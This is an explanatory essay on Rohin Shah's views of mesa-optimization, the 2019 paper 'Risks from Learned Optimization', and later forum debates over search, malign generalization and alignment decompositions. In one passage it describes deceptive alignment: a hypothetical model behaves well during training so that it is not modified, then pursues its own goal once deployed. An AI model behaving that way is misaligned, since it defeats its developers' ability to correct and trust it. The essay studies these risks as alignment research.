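# Rohin Shah's views on mesa-optimization and "Risks from Learned Optimization"

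## The 2019 paper and its argument that training can produce optimizers

Mesa-optimization occurs when machine learning produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Such a model searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) coined the term, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". It argued that such a model could be dangerous because its internal objective need not match the one its developers trained it on.

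"Risks from Learned Optimization" thanks Rohin Shah for feedback on earlier versions. He was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. CHAI's profile page, *Rohin Shah*, lists his later post as research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. He first responded warmly to the paper, writing in the newsletter that a misaligned mesa-optimizer was the source of existential risk that worried him most. He also thought mesa-optimizers quite likely if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), because gradient descent, the usual training method, seemed too weak an optimizer to produce that much capability by itself. He later came to doubt that advanced models would run the kind of search that defines a mesa-optimizer, but still expected that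 some would competently pursue the wrong thing.

### Optimizers and their objectives

To train a model, developers choose a score and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, usually in many small steps, to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the score the base objective. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Both training processes and models can meet this definition.

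Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, training gives an image classifier its low error, and the classifier generally optimizes nothing when it labels a picture. A network that predicted the results of several plans and chose the one with the best predicted result would be an optimizer. If training produced such a network, it would be a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it used to choose between plans would be its mesa-objective.

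Shah's newsletter illustrates the difference with a search over programs that play tic-tac-toe. Early on, the search may find heuristics, rules that map a situation straight to a good action: take the center, complete a row of two. Later it may find minimax, an algorithm that looks ahead through the possible moves and selects the best. Minimax is a mesa-optimizer and the set of rules is not, even if the two play equally well. (Hubinger and colleagues use the same game to make the opposite point. Simple rules suffice for perfect play, so training has no need to find a search.)

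"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioral objective, which is the objective a system appears to pursue. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, would recover this objective. Any object has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be described as perfectly pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Saying that a system has a mesa-objective is a stronger claim, because it requires the system to run a search guided by that objective.

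Evolution is the paper's main example. Natural selection acts as a base optimizer, and its base objective is roughly the spread of an organism's genes. Plants carry out heuristics that selection tuned in advance, while human brains also plan for things like food, company and avoiding pain. Hardly anyone values the frequency of their own alleles, and a person who decides not to have children does well by their own standard but badly by evolution's. "Risks from Learned Optimization" presents this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. Hubinger was more guarded in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he called humans a relatively non-central case. He granted that nobody compares alternatives before moving each muscle, but said that people clearly search and plan at least some of the time.

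Two separate alignment problems follow. Outer alignment, in the paper, means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The inner gap can open because training never scores the mesa-objective directly. On the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective, the authors write:

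θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ is the model's parameters, π is a policy (a rule for acting), and E is an expected value. Training scores each parameter setting by the policy it produces. O_mesa affects the score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior in training get the same score.

If developers reward a model for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red, then "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the model may navigate as skillfully as before, but to the red objects. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

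"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that we should expect proxies because they are easy to compute. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without making that inference.

Hubinger and colleagues are most troubled by deceptive alignment, which they define as a form of pseudo-alignment in which the mesa-optimizer models the base objective and optimizes for it only to keep training from changing its mesa-objective. They set three conditions for it. First, the mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates. Second, the model must represent that training selects it for some base objective, and must have some idea what that objective is. Third, the model must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

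"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a small grid with a corner A, which the base objective rewards, and a corner B, which the mesa-objective favors. The model runs five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. If the model goes to B during training, training changes its objective to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A search that ranks plans by total visits to B will therefore select good behavior during training and bad behavior afterwards. The argument assumes a model that compares plans across training and deployment by a single stable objective, which a collection of heuristics might well not do.

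### Two reasons to expect search

To explain why training might produce a search, Hubinger and colleagues begin with optimization power, the number of times a process cuts the space of candidates in half. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, or ten bits. They hypothesize that guaranteeing a given level of performance in an environment requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply those bits beforehand by tuning heuristics, or the model can supply them by searching when it acts.

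"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that diverse situations favor a model that does its own search. A heuristic fixed in training has to work in every situation where it applies, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if that situation never came up before. The paper gives the example of chess, Go and shogi, where the best systems of the time used a hand-coded tree search guided by learned heuristics. According to the paper, a plain network that learned to play chess well under reasonable limits on computation would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

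The other main argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is about compression, and it could apply even when there is only one situation to master. Base optimizers generally favor simpler models, and a general path-finding algorithm takes fewer bits to describe than turn-by-turn directions through a long maze. Training that favors short descriptions strongly enough might therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even if training included only one. Real training methods may not favor short programs that strongly, and the paper says it is less clear to what extent realistic base optimizers would select for mesa-optimizers.

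### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues put the diversity argument into a formula. Let P be the base optimizer's total optimization power in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let N be the number of different situations, x the optimization power that the model itself applies in each one, and f(x) the power that training must use up to build a model capable of that. Whatever training has left over, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics, and it has to stretch across all N situations. The model's own x bits are available in full every time. Training then settles on

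x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0.

As N grows, the share from tuning shrinks toward zero and x is what remains.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives no numbers, so the values here are illustrative: P = 1,000, f(x) = 50x and x is at most 10. Ten bits at run time is like choosing the best of about a thousand options. Building the full ten-bit search takes 500 bits and leaves 500 for tuning.

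| Number of situations (N) | Heuristics alone (x = 0) | Full search (x = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |

Each extra bit of search adds 1 to the total and takes away 50/N, so search gives the higher total once N exceeds 50. Since that loss is linear, an intermediate amount of search never beats both extremes. Both columns fall as N rises because diversity makes the problem harder for either kind of model, though less so for search.

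The result assumes that each situation requires a completely distinct policy, that a bit of tuning and a bit of run-time search are worth the same and simply add up, that training finds the best x, and that f(x) does not depend on N. "Risks from Learned Optimization" justifies the last assumption by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is applied. It calls the setup a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

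Readers objected to two of these when the authors posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. One reader called the independence of f(x) from N blatantly false for any realistic optimizer, because a useful search must include knowledge of its domain. Many problems that are intractable in general become easy for an algorithm that exploits their special structure. An author replied that f(x) would certainly vary with the environment, but probably less than the amount of optimization needed.

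The argument depends heavily on that "probably". Suppose f(x) rose in proportion to N, so that f(x) = cNx for some constant c. The expression becomes P/N + (1 − c)x, and whether search helps then depends only on c. More diversity would not favor search, and because f(x) cannot exceed P, the maximum amount of search would shrink as N grew.

Another reader observed that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. This weakens the assumption that different situations need different policies. If the 100 situations in the table called for only ten different policies, training could tune for those ten, and heuristics would beat search by 100 to 60. So the model behind the table supports the claim that diversity favors search when situations share little except the usefulness of searching. It doesn't show how often real tasks are like that.

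### What counts against search

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also lists several pressures against learned optimizers, the most important of which is running time. Search is slow, so if training penalizes slow models, or the architecture allows only a fixed amount of computation before each output, a model does better with heuristics worked out in advance. Developers in 2019 typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, and the paper argues that this favored heuristics in many systems of the time. The constraint is weaker for a model that can store intermediate results, since it has longer to finish a calculation.

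A time penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but any that do arise are more likely to have proxy objectives that are quick to compute. Shah's Alignment Newsletter generalized this, saying that whatever pushes training toward heuristics and proxies makes a mesa-optimizer less likely to appear, but more likely to be misaligned if it does.

Training may also be unable to reach a search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a model through small local changes, so it needs a path along which performance rises fairly steadily, but much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. Developers can reduce the need for a learned search by hand-coding a search into the system or by training many narrow systems instead of a single general one.

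"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that the systems of its time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that the phenomenon would probably arise mainly in more advanced ones. The closest existing work, according to the paper, was research in which a network trained on many different tasks seemed to have learned its own learning procedure. The paper describes its own work as "still only speculative". Two years later, Hubinger guessed on AXRP that most trained systems still lacked the structure required for mesa-optimization. He thought OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, was mostly heuristics, although its behavioral objective was clearly to win.

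### Why the definition looks inside the model

A definition based on behavior would have been easier to apply, but Hubinger explained in the same interview why the paper does not use one. A model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics can act identically throughout training and then diverge in new situations, so a developer cannot tell from training data which of the two they have. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies toward some solutions over others. To judge whether those biases favor optimizers, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is.

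If a model contains a mesa-objective, researchers can hope to find it and compare it with the one they wanted before the model encounters a situation where the two would lead to different behavior. Hubinger and colleagues name interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as a way to learn whether a system is optimizing and for what. They would also like to use formal verification to check for dangerous optimization, but note that nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check against.

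The objective could be hard to find even when it exists. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described to Hubinger a program whose variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path and whose "my_maximizer" is actually a minimizer, so the program finds short paths. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that a tool that could read the labels but not the implementation would mislead its user.

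A reader of the online introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* doubted that the internal objective was worth singling out. The reader argued that a behavioral description might keep predicting well in new situations while a mesa-objective might not, for instance when a planner relies on a learned model of the world that fails outside its training data. A coauthor replied that the internal view predicts this failure, because someone who knows that a system makes decisions by evaluating X knows to look for trouble wherever that evaluation loses its connection to the rest of the system, but was not sure this rebuttal was right. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

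## Why Shah doubts that trained models will run an explicit search

Shah first raised doubts in 2019, in the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. The post argues that search generalizes well. Shah replied that it does so only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. He thought it "extremely unclear" whether a learned search would do all of this well enough.

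The post's main evidence came from board games. Shah pointed out that DeepMind gave AlphaZero, its system for chess, Go and shogi, the exact rules, so its hand-coded tree search could compute the result of every move. The systems that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft had to learn how their games worked, and their developers did not use AlphaZero's approach. DeepMind weakened this point later in 2019 with MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, planned with a hand-coded search, and matched AlphaZero at chess.

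### Heuristics at any level of performance

Shah also expected AlphaZero's network to play very well without the tree search, and to keep improving with more computation and a larger network. Hubinger believed that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. He suspected that it was already doing some search internally and would have to do more search to match the full system.

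Hubinger thought that heuristics do pretty well, that adding search does better, and that more search keeps helping. Shah agreed, but claimed that heuristics alone are enough for "arbitrary levels of performance". He thought that training with all the computing resources in the world could produce a very large bundle of heuristics that plays chess well. He suspected that even if a current network did run something like a tree search, a larger one trained the same way would not. Shah's view therefore predicts less internal search as networks grow and improve, whereas Hubinger's predicts more.

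Shah did expect the best chess player at any given level of computation to include a small hand-coded search on top of the learned heuristics. That would not be mesa-optimization, because programmers would have written the search.

Another commenter replied with a game that heuristics seemingly cannot play. It uses SHA-256, a function that turns any string into 256 random-looking bits, called its hash. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end of the string, and the program replaces the result with its hash. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1.

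In chess, an extra queen is a good sign that a player is winning. The hash game has no such signs, because changing one letter scrambles everything that follows. The commenter also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. If the final bit behaves like a coin flip, a player who picks letters blindly wins half the time. Computing both results of the last move raises that to three times in four, since the player loses only if both are losses. Computing all eight endings of the last three moves raises it to 255 times in 256.

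Memorizing the answers works only for the first version. It always starts from the same empty string, so the first player can face just 341 different positions. If the game started from a random 256-bit string, a table of answers would need about 10^77 rows.

Shah conceded the point and said that he had meant "realistic" tasks, which he did not yet know how to define. The claim is hard to test without a definition, and it is true by definition if a task counts as realistic only when heuristics are enough to solve it. Perhaps the best reading is that realistic tasks contain patterns a learner can pick up from experience, whereas a hash function is designed to destroy such patterns.

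The game doesn't support Hubinger's side much either, because it shows that some tasks need search but not that training would produce a network that searches. To search the game, a network would first have to learn to compute SHA-256, and a partly correct version would probably predict the winner no better than chance. Gradient descent would have no gradual path to follow, which is the reachability problem from the 2019 paper. Shah later said he wouldn't be surprised if a network got some accuracy on the one-player version even without memorizing it, though he did not explain how.

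### What Shah counts as search

A commenter proposed machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah replied that humans, and systems that have learned how to learn through training, both learn reasonably well without search, "depending on how loose you are with your definition". The commenter described watching a child play logic puzzles, who at first tried random moves and backtracked, later recognized solutions early, and went back to trial and error when the puzzles got harder. Shah agreed that simulating moves in a game with known rules seems like search, but he said that people usually don't have a good model of the system they are dealing with, and then they need something else.

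He did not count following a gradient as search either. Hubinger and colleagues do, since they treat training as an optimizer that searches through possible models, so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Shah added that standard learning algorithms still fit the mesa-optimization story well enough, because they have a clearly delineated objective. This suggests that he cared more about whether a model contains a separate objective than about whether it compares options.

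Shah predicted that training would produce systems with broad capabilities they could use in fairly unfamiliar domains, but without "two clean parts", an objective and a capability that serves it. Such a system would have no single obvious mesa-objective off-distribution. He gave the example of people, who are often unsure what their goals are and who change them. Someone may want a family and then decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling.

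The commenter asked whether a mixed design would be much more efficient than a divided one. If not, developers might use interpretability tools to force a clean division. Shah suspected, but was not sure, that the mixed design would be more efficient, mainly because humans and animals seem to have it. He thought it quite plausible that developers would build something more interpretable than evolution did, which would favor a divided design. He didn't know whether dividing a system would make it safer.

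Shah said explicitly that he was predicting what such systems would look like, not arguing that they would be safe. They could be more dangerous than the mesa-optimizers in the paper because they might change their objectives, or safer because people might convince them to adopt goals like ours. The commenter pressed the first possibility, asking how anyone would know that a system as messy as a human won't one day change its mind about following rules. Shah didn't answer that question, but said that the paper's picture was not fully accurate and that an accurate one would help people find solutions.

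### The cost of search

Shah returned to the subject in 2022, in comments on John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed to "retarget the search" by finding the search process inside a trained model and pointing it at a target that people choose. He offered this as a starting point and said that one way it might fail is if the model has no search that can be retargeted.

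Shah called the proposal an interesting baseline, but thought that the systems we care about would probably not run a retargetable search. He preferred methods that can use partial interpretability, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A debater could point out that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody could find a search inside either system.

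Another researcher, Evan R. Murphy, asked why Shah thought the search would be missing. Shah's first reason was that explicit search is "a very specific claim about how intelligence works". He therefore gave it a low prior (its probability before looking at the evidence), and the arguments for it seemed to him too weak to raise it much. How persuasive this is depends on how one divides up the possibilities. "No explicit search" starts out more probable because it covers an enormous range of designs, but a reader who finds the arguments from diversity and compression stronger than Shah does could still conclude that explicit search is more likely.

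His second reason was limited computation. A model limited to 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans and choose the best. Even at one operation per plan, it could consider only one in every 10^85. Shah found it very plausible that a model would compare ten plans, or even a million, but then "most of the action is in which plans were generated".

If the quality of the generated plans follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Generating 100,000 times as many plans adds about 3.4 standard deviations. A single plan from a better generator, with a mean five standard deviations higher, would on average be slightly better than the best of the million.

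The 2019 paper's measure gives a similar result. Picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 halvings, and choosing among a million accounts for only 20 of them. If the model's million candidates include a plan that good, the generator accounts for the other 312. This is a problem for Wentworth's proposal, because if the generator has learned to produce plans that suit the old target, searching with a new target can only pick the best of those plans.

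(Shah wrote this before developers released reasoning models, which spend far more computation on each answer, and a later commenter called the argument from cost "quite ironic in retrospect".)

One commenter agreed that the generator accounts for most of a plan's quality, but still expected something like retargetable search. Considering roughly 100 times as many plans can improve the chosen plan by a few standard deviations, as long as the model judges plans better than at random. In the example above, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. If the model's judgments correlate only 0.5 with true quality, the gain falls to about 1.25 standard deviations, which is still useful.

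The same commenter asked where good generators come from. A model can easily learn one if somebody has already collected examples, but a new and difficult problem may have few or none. The model would then have to explore deliberately and run experiments, and general planning looks like a good tool for that. This objection seems to address the weakest part of Shah's case, because training cannot tune heuristics for problems unlike any seen in training.

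### Wentworth and A* search

Wentworth thought Shah was treating all search as brute force. His counterexample was A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost still to go. A good estimate lets it skip most of the bad routes. (Computer scientists call this estimate a heuristic, but it is a guess about distance, not a rule for acting.)

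Shah replied that he had meant to include A*, and that retargeting it would require changing the estimate as well as the goal. He said A* estimates are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". Wentworth answered that algorithms can generate these estimates automatically by relaxing the problem (ignoring some of its constraints). In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is easy to calculate and works as an estimate for any start and destination. Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods like this, along with stored estimates that depend on the environment but very little on the goal.

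To pin down the disagreement, Shah described two possible systems. The first is itself an A* search. It has a model of the world and a fixed goal, and it carries out the first step of the best plan it finds. Because its goal never changes, Shah saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. The second system uses A* as a subroutine. It formulates subgoals, passes them to the search and acts on the results.

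Wentworth had roughly the subroutine in mind. Shah was surprised because he did not consider such a system a mesa-optimizer, and he asked, "what would its mesa objective be?" He also asked why gradient descent hadn't already fixed the target to be reward, if developers could replace the part that sets the subgoals with a fixed target and lose nothing. Wentworth answered that the search has to stay flexible because it calls itself. To solve a large problem, it splits off smaller ones and searches for solutions to those. Developers would change only the "outermost call", the problem at the top.

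Shah accepted this as a plausible design. He agreed that his argument from cost did not clearly apply to it, and said that recursion was the main thing he had not been thinking about. But he still expected real systems to be much more tuned to their training domains, with search in "a more cursory role", and he kept his low prior.

The concession leaves open whether there is a single outermost call to find. Shah and Wentworth disagreed about this even for people. Wentworth thought that with good enough tools one could basically retarget an adult human, since we already do it whenever we give someone a job. He listed tasks that a colleague had taken on, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah expected retargeting to be hard. Wentworth's examples show that people can plan for many different goals, but not that one part of the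 brain holds the top-level goal, since a person can also turn a task down or lose interest in it.

### The 70 percent estimate

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, interviewed Shah in August 2019 (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). He put the chance of AGI within two decades by roughly current techniques at 30 to 40 percent. If that happened, he put the probability that the AGI would be a mesa-optimizer at "maybe 70%". Multiplying the two gives a 21 to 28 percent chance that AGI arrives this way and is a mesa-optimizer.

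Shah's reasoning in the interview explains much of this apparent contradiction with his comments from the same year. He predicted that the inner optimizer would be a "mishmash" of heuristics pointing in a particular direction, and that its objectives would be no easier to separate from its intelligence than a human's are. He told AI Impacts that this made him less confident in the standard arguments for AI risk, most of which assume a clean separation, but did not give him an argument for safety.

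Shah made the broad meaning explicit in a 2020 comment, which argued that AGI from deep learning implies mesa-optimization. He used the definition in Alex Flint's essay "The ground of optimization", which identifies an optimizing system by its behavior: it tends to move toward a set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it. Shah reasoned that deep learning needs too much data for anyone to reach human performance by training separately on every task. If deep learning does lead to AGI, it must do so by creating a new, general optimizing system, which is the AGI.

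A reader objected that a large predictive model with a simple interface might qualify as an AGI without seeming like mesa-optimization. Shah agreed that it didn't fit the 2019 paper's definition, but said he disliked that definition. He usually used the term to mean something like "running the model parameters instantiates a computation that does 'reasoning'", which the example did fit. He thought Flint's approach had the advantage of making "search" and "mesa objective" less natural concepts. The system might even take its goals from human instructions.

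Shah could therefore expect training to produce mesa-optimizers in the broad sense of general optimizing systems, and still doubt that they would search according to an explicit objective. This reading fits most of what he said. It also means that his 70 percent estimate is not for the kind of system that "Risks from Learned Optimization" defined, and he gave AI Impacts no separate estimate for that kind.

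Some of Shah's remarks in the interview fit less well with this doubt. He explained mesa-optimization with minimax, which is a clear case of explicit search. He also said that evolution could not really get good replicators by heuristics and had to create humans, who can optimize for themselves. Yet in the comments he had claimed that heuristics were enough for realistic tasks, which surely include surviving and reproducing. Perhaps he meant that simple reflexes are not enough, while a brain made of many heuristics can learn and plan, but he did not say so.

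His use of the term also changed. In 2022 he told Wentworth that a system with a search subroutine was not a mesa-optimizer, although it would easily have met the broad definition he used in 2020. At least one forum reader asked whether he had changed his mind, since he seemed to have both predicted mesa-optimizers and doubted them. The 2019 interview suggests that his view of advanced AI changed less than his use of the term.

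### Learning algorithms inside networks

The two meanings also caused confusion in 2020, when a popular forum post discussed work by the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained networks with memory on families of related tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks could work out which machine paid best in a new game without further changes to their parameters. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers arise spontaneously.

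Shah objected that the result followed clearly from basic reinforcement learning theory. If the best machine changes from game to game and the network can remember earlier payouts, the best policy uses that memory, and successful training will find a policy that adapts. He compared the reaction to that of readers who conclude from an experiment that boiling water is dangerous.

Another commenter distinguished locating a task from learning one. A network locates a task when it already knows what to do in many environments and only has to work out which one it is in, as the slot-machine player does. It learns a task when it gains new capabilities as it runs. Shah said the work was roughly zero evidence of mesa-optimization in the sense of learning new tasks.

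Hubinger agreed that it was not new evidence, because his definition depends on the networks' internal structure, which the results did not reveal. He thought earlier work cited in the 2019 paper was a better example, but even that paper took no position on whether current systems were mesa-optimizers.

In the same thread, Shah wrote that he was "continually sad but not surprised" that people on the forum treated mesa-optimizers as separate from the problem of models whose capabilities generalize while their objectives do not.

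## How Shah restates the problem in terms of generalization

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the forum, made a similar complaint in December 2019, arguing that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow. It seemed to exclude people, the standard example, because most of what they do involves no explicit search. It also excluded some models that fail in just the way "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns about. Shah wrote in his newsletter that he strongly agreed, but that his agreement was not independent evidence because Barnett had written the post right after talking with him.

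### Keys and chests

Barnett's main example is a game he had proposed a few months earlier. An agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In the training mazes keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that always heads for the nearest key keeps bumping into chests and scores well.

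Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 30 chests. An agent that pursues chests and an agent that pursues keys can each open 3 chests, so they score the same. In a maze with 30 keys and 3 chests, the agent that pursues chests picks up a key and looks for a chest. The agent that pursues keys keeps collecting keys it can't use, and opens a chest only if one is in its path.

A small feedforward network, which passes each observation through its layers once, could behave like the second agent without any search. Barnett suggested it might follow a wall until it sees a key and then move toward the key. Such a network has no mesa-objective as the 2019 paper defines the term, but it would competently do the wrong thing off-distribution.

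Barnett called this malign generalization, a term he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It means that developers train a system to do X, but after deployment it does Y, which is so bad that they would rather it had failed completely. The game illustrates how such a failure could arise, but a pile of useless keys isn't bad enough to illustrate the harm it could do.

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", had already described this kind of failure in *2-D Robustness* (2019). Outside its training distribution, a model can lose its competence, or it can stay competent while pursuing something other than the base objective. Mikulik proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment. On this view, more robust capabilities are not always better, since a model with the wrong objective may do less damage if it becomes less competent in new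 situations. He acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities.

Wei Dai, another forum member, asked Barnett for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett answered with a simulated lunar lander in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). Two flags mark the real landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red. The agent learns a short list of rules, such as which thrusters to fire when red ground is to its left. If the pad is later blue and a crater is red, the agent steers skillfully to the crater. Barnett then imagined a much more capable agent with the same outer structure, whose rules call subroutines that prove theorems or plan routes. The subroutines might search, but the fault would lie in the rules that decide when to use them.

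Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case, and he thought interpretability tools could read such an objective fairly easily. He also thought a model needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about that. He worried more about a model whose objective and search keep changing each other, and noted that people seem to work this way. That is close to the mixed design Shah expected. Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could run on heuristics, but observed in his newsletter that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing.

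### Three levels of concern

In the discussion of Barnett's first post, Shah distinguished three things that people might worry about:

- **Most general:** the trained model generalizes in some arbitrary bad way.
- **Middle:** the model generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective. "Goal" has the sense of the intentional stance here: an observer attributes a goal because doing so predicts behavior, without claiming anything about the model's internals.
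- **Most specific:** the model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes.

The key collector belongs to the middle level. Shah thought that most people who read the 2019 paper started to worry about the most specific level, and he wanted them to worry about the middle one instead and test their proposed solutions against it. Ideally a solution would also handle the most general level, but he expected most to fail there and didn't think this necessarily ruled them out. If people were going to worry about the wrong level, he preferred one that was too general.

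Mikulik basically agreed. He thought the essential claim was that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that training used to select it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. He was happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers, and regretted that the paper had tied the two claims together. But he thought that talking only about malign generalization was too limiting, because he expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured. Shah answered that if mesa-optimization doesn't describe people, it can't be the right view. He wanted researchers to retreat to malign generalization while they looked for a better view.

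Another commenter objected that a system can be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time, and gave the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol would leave only if she found a door open, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the other hour working on a breakout. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, all five will fail together by chance once in 100,000 times. That is enough to hold Carol, but Bob will find a way to make them all fail at once. Bob is therefore nearly as dangerous as Alice from the prison architect's point of view, even though his psychology is more like Carol's.

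Shah did not dispute the danger. He replied that the argument for risk needs only a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective doesn't, and that Bob could be such a system. The definition matters because it affects which solutions people try. Someone who pictures Alice might build a tool to find the mesa-objective in a network's parameters. Shah did not think such a tool would work on Bob, but he didn't explain why. A tool might still detect Bob's plans during the hour when he makes them, so his objection seems strongest against tools that assume a single objective governs everything the model does.

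### Hubinger's decomposition

In November 2020 Hubinger published a set of definitions that divide alignment into smaller problems. At the top is impact alignment: the agent takes no actions that we would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The rest are:

- **Intent alignment:** the best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective would be impact aligned with humans.
- **Capability robustness:** the agent performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution.
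- **Outer alignment:** every model that performs optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and infinite data, would be intent aligned.
- **Objective robustness:** the best policy for the agent's behavioral objective would be impact aligned with the base objective.
- **Inner alignment:** the best policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective.

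They fit together as follows:

inner alignment → objective robustness (if the model is a mesa-optimizer)

outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Each arrow means that solving the problems on the left solves the one on the right. Inner alignment is therefore one way to achieve objective robustness. It isn't the only way, because a model with no mesa-objective can still pursue the intended objective in new situations.

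In the maze example, the reward is outer aligned if the developers want open chests and nothing else matters. In a large maze full of keys, the agent still finds its way around and gathers keys, so it is capability robust. But the best possible key collector would leave chests closed, so objective robustness fails and intent alignment fails with it. Inner alignment doesn't apply, because the small network has no mesa-objective. If the agent did run an internal search for ways to get keys, the same behavior would also be an inner alignment failure.

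### Shah's decomposition

In June 2021, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco compared Hubinger's scheme, which they called the objective-focused approach, with Shah's, which they called the generalization-focused approach. Shah's has two parts, "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations". The first requires a base objective that produces the behavior developers want on the training distribution, which is all that outer alignment means in this approach. The second is about robustness, which still covers both capabilities and objectives but does not depend on a sharp distinction between them.

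The key collector passes the first test, since it opens about as many chests in training as the scarce keys allow. Whether it passes the second depends on the consequences of its behavior. If it just wastes time in a maze full of keys, it is useless but harmless, and developers might consider that acceptable. If it takes keys that people need, it fails. Both cases have the same flaw under Hubinger's scheme, which is based on comparing objectives, whereas Shah's distinguishes a disappointing result from a catastrophic one.

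Shah told Demski in 2021 that he himself had probably originated the approach, but that the credit arguably belonged to "Two guarantees", a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shah recalled saying something like "daemons are just distributional shift" in a talk in August 2018, before the mesa-optimization paper came out. "Daemon" was an earlier name for a mesa-optimizer, and distributional shift is a change in the situations a model encounters.

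In his slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah explained why he wanted a different account of the risk. He argued that such an account needs a development model of how people will build AGI and a risk model of how that AGI leads to catastrophe. The story of a utility maximizer that seeks power and resources had a risk model but no development model, and deep learning had the reverse problem. In Shah's own candidate account, neural networks acquire general skills from diverse tasks. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic starting. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large impact, but no longer does what we want.

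### The trouble with behavioral objectives

Koch and Langosco mainly object to the behavioral objective in Hubinger's scheme. If inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always acts optimally, the objective it recovers can be just a restatement of the policy, such as the bottle cap's objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An agent that spins in circles in a large maze would then count as highly capable, because its objective would be to spin, and no agent could ever fail at capability robustness.

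The method could allow for mistakes, but then someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect strange preferences. Using only the behavior seen so far doesn't help either, because many objectives fit that behavior but imply different actions in new situations. Anyone who knew what the agent would do in every situation would already know whether it was safe.

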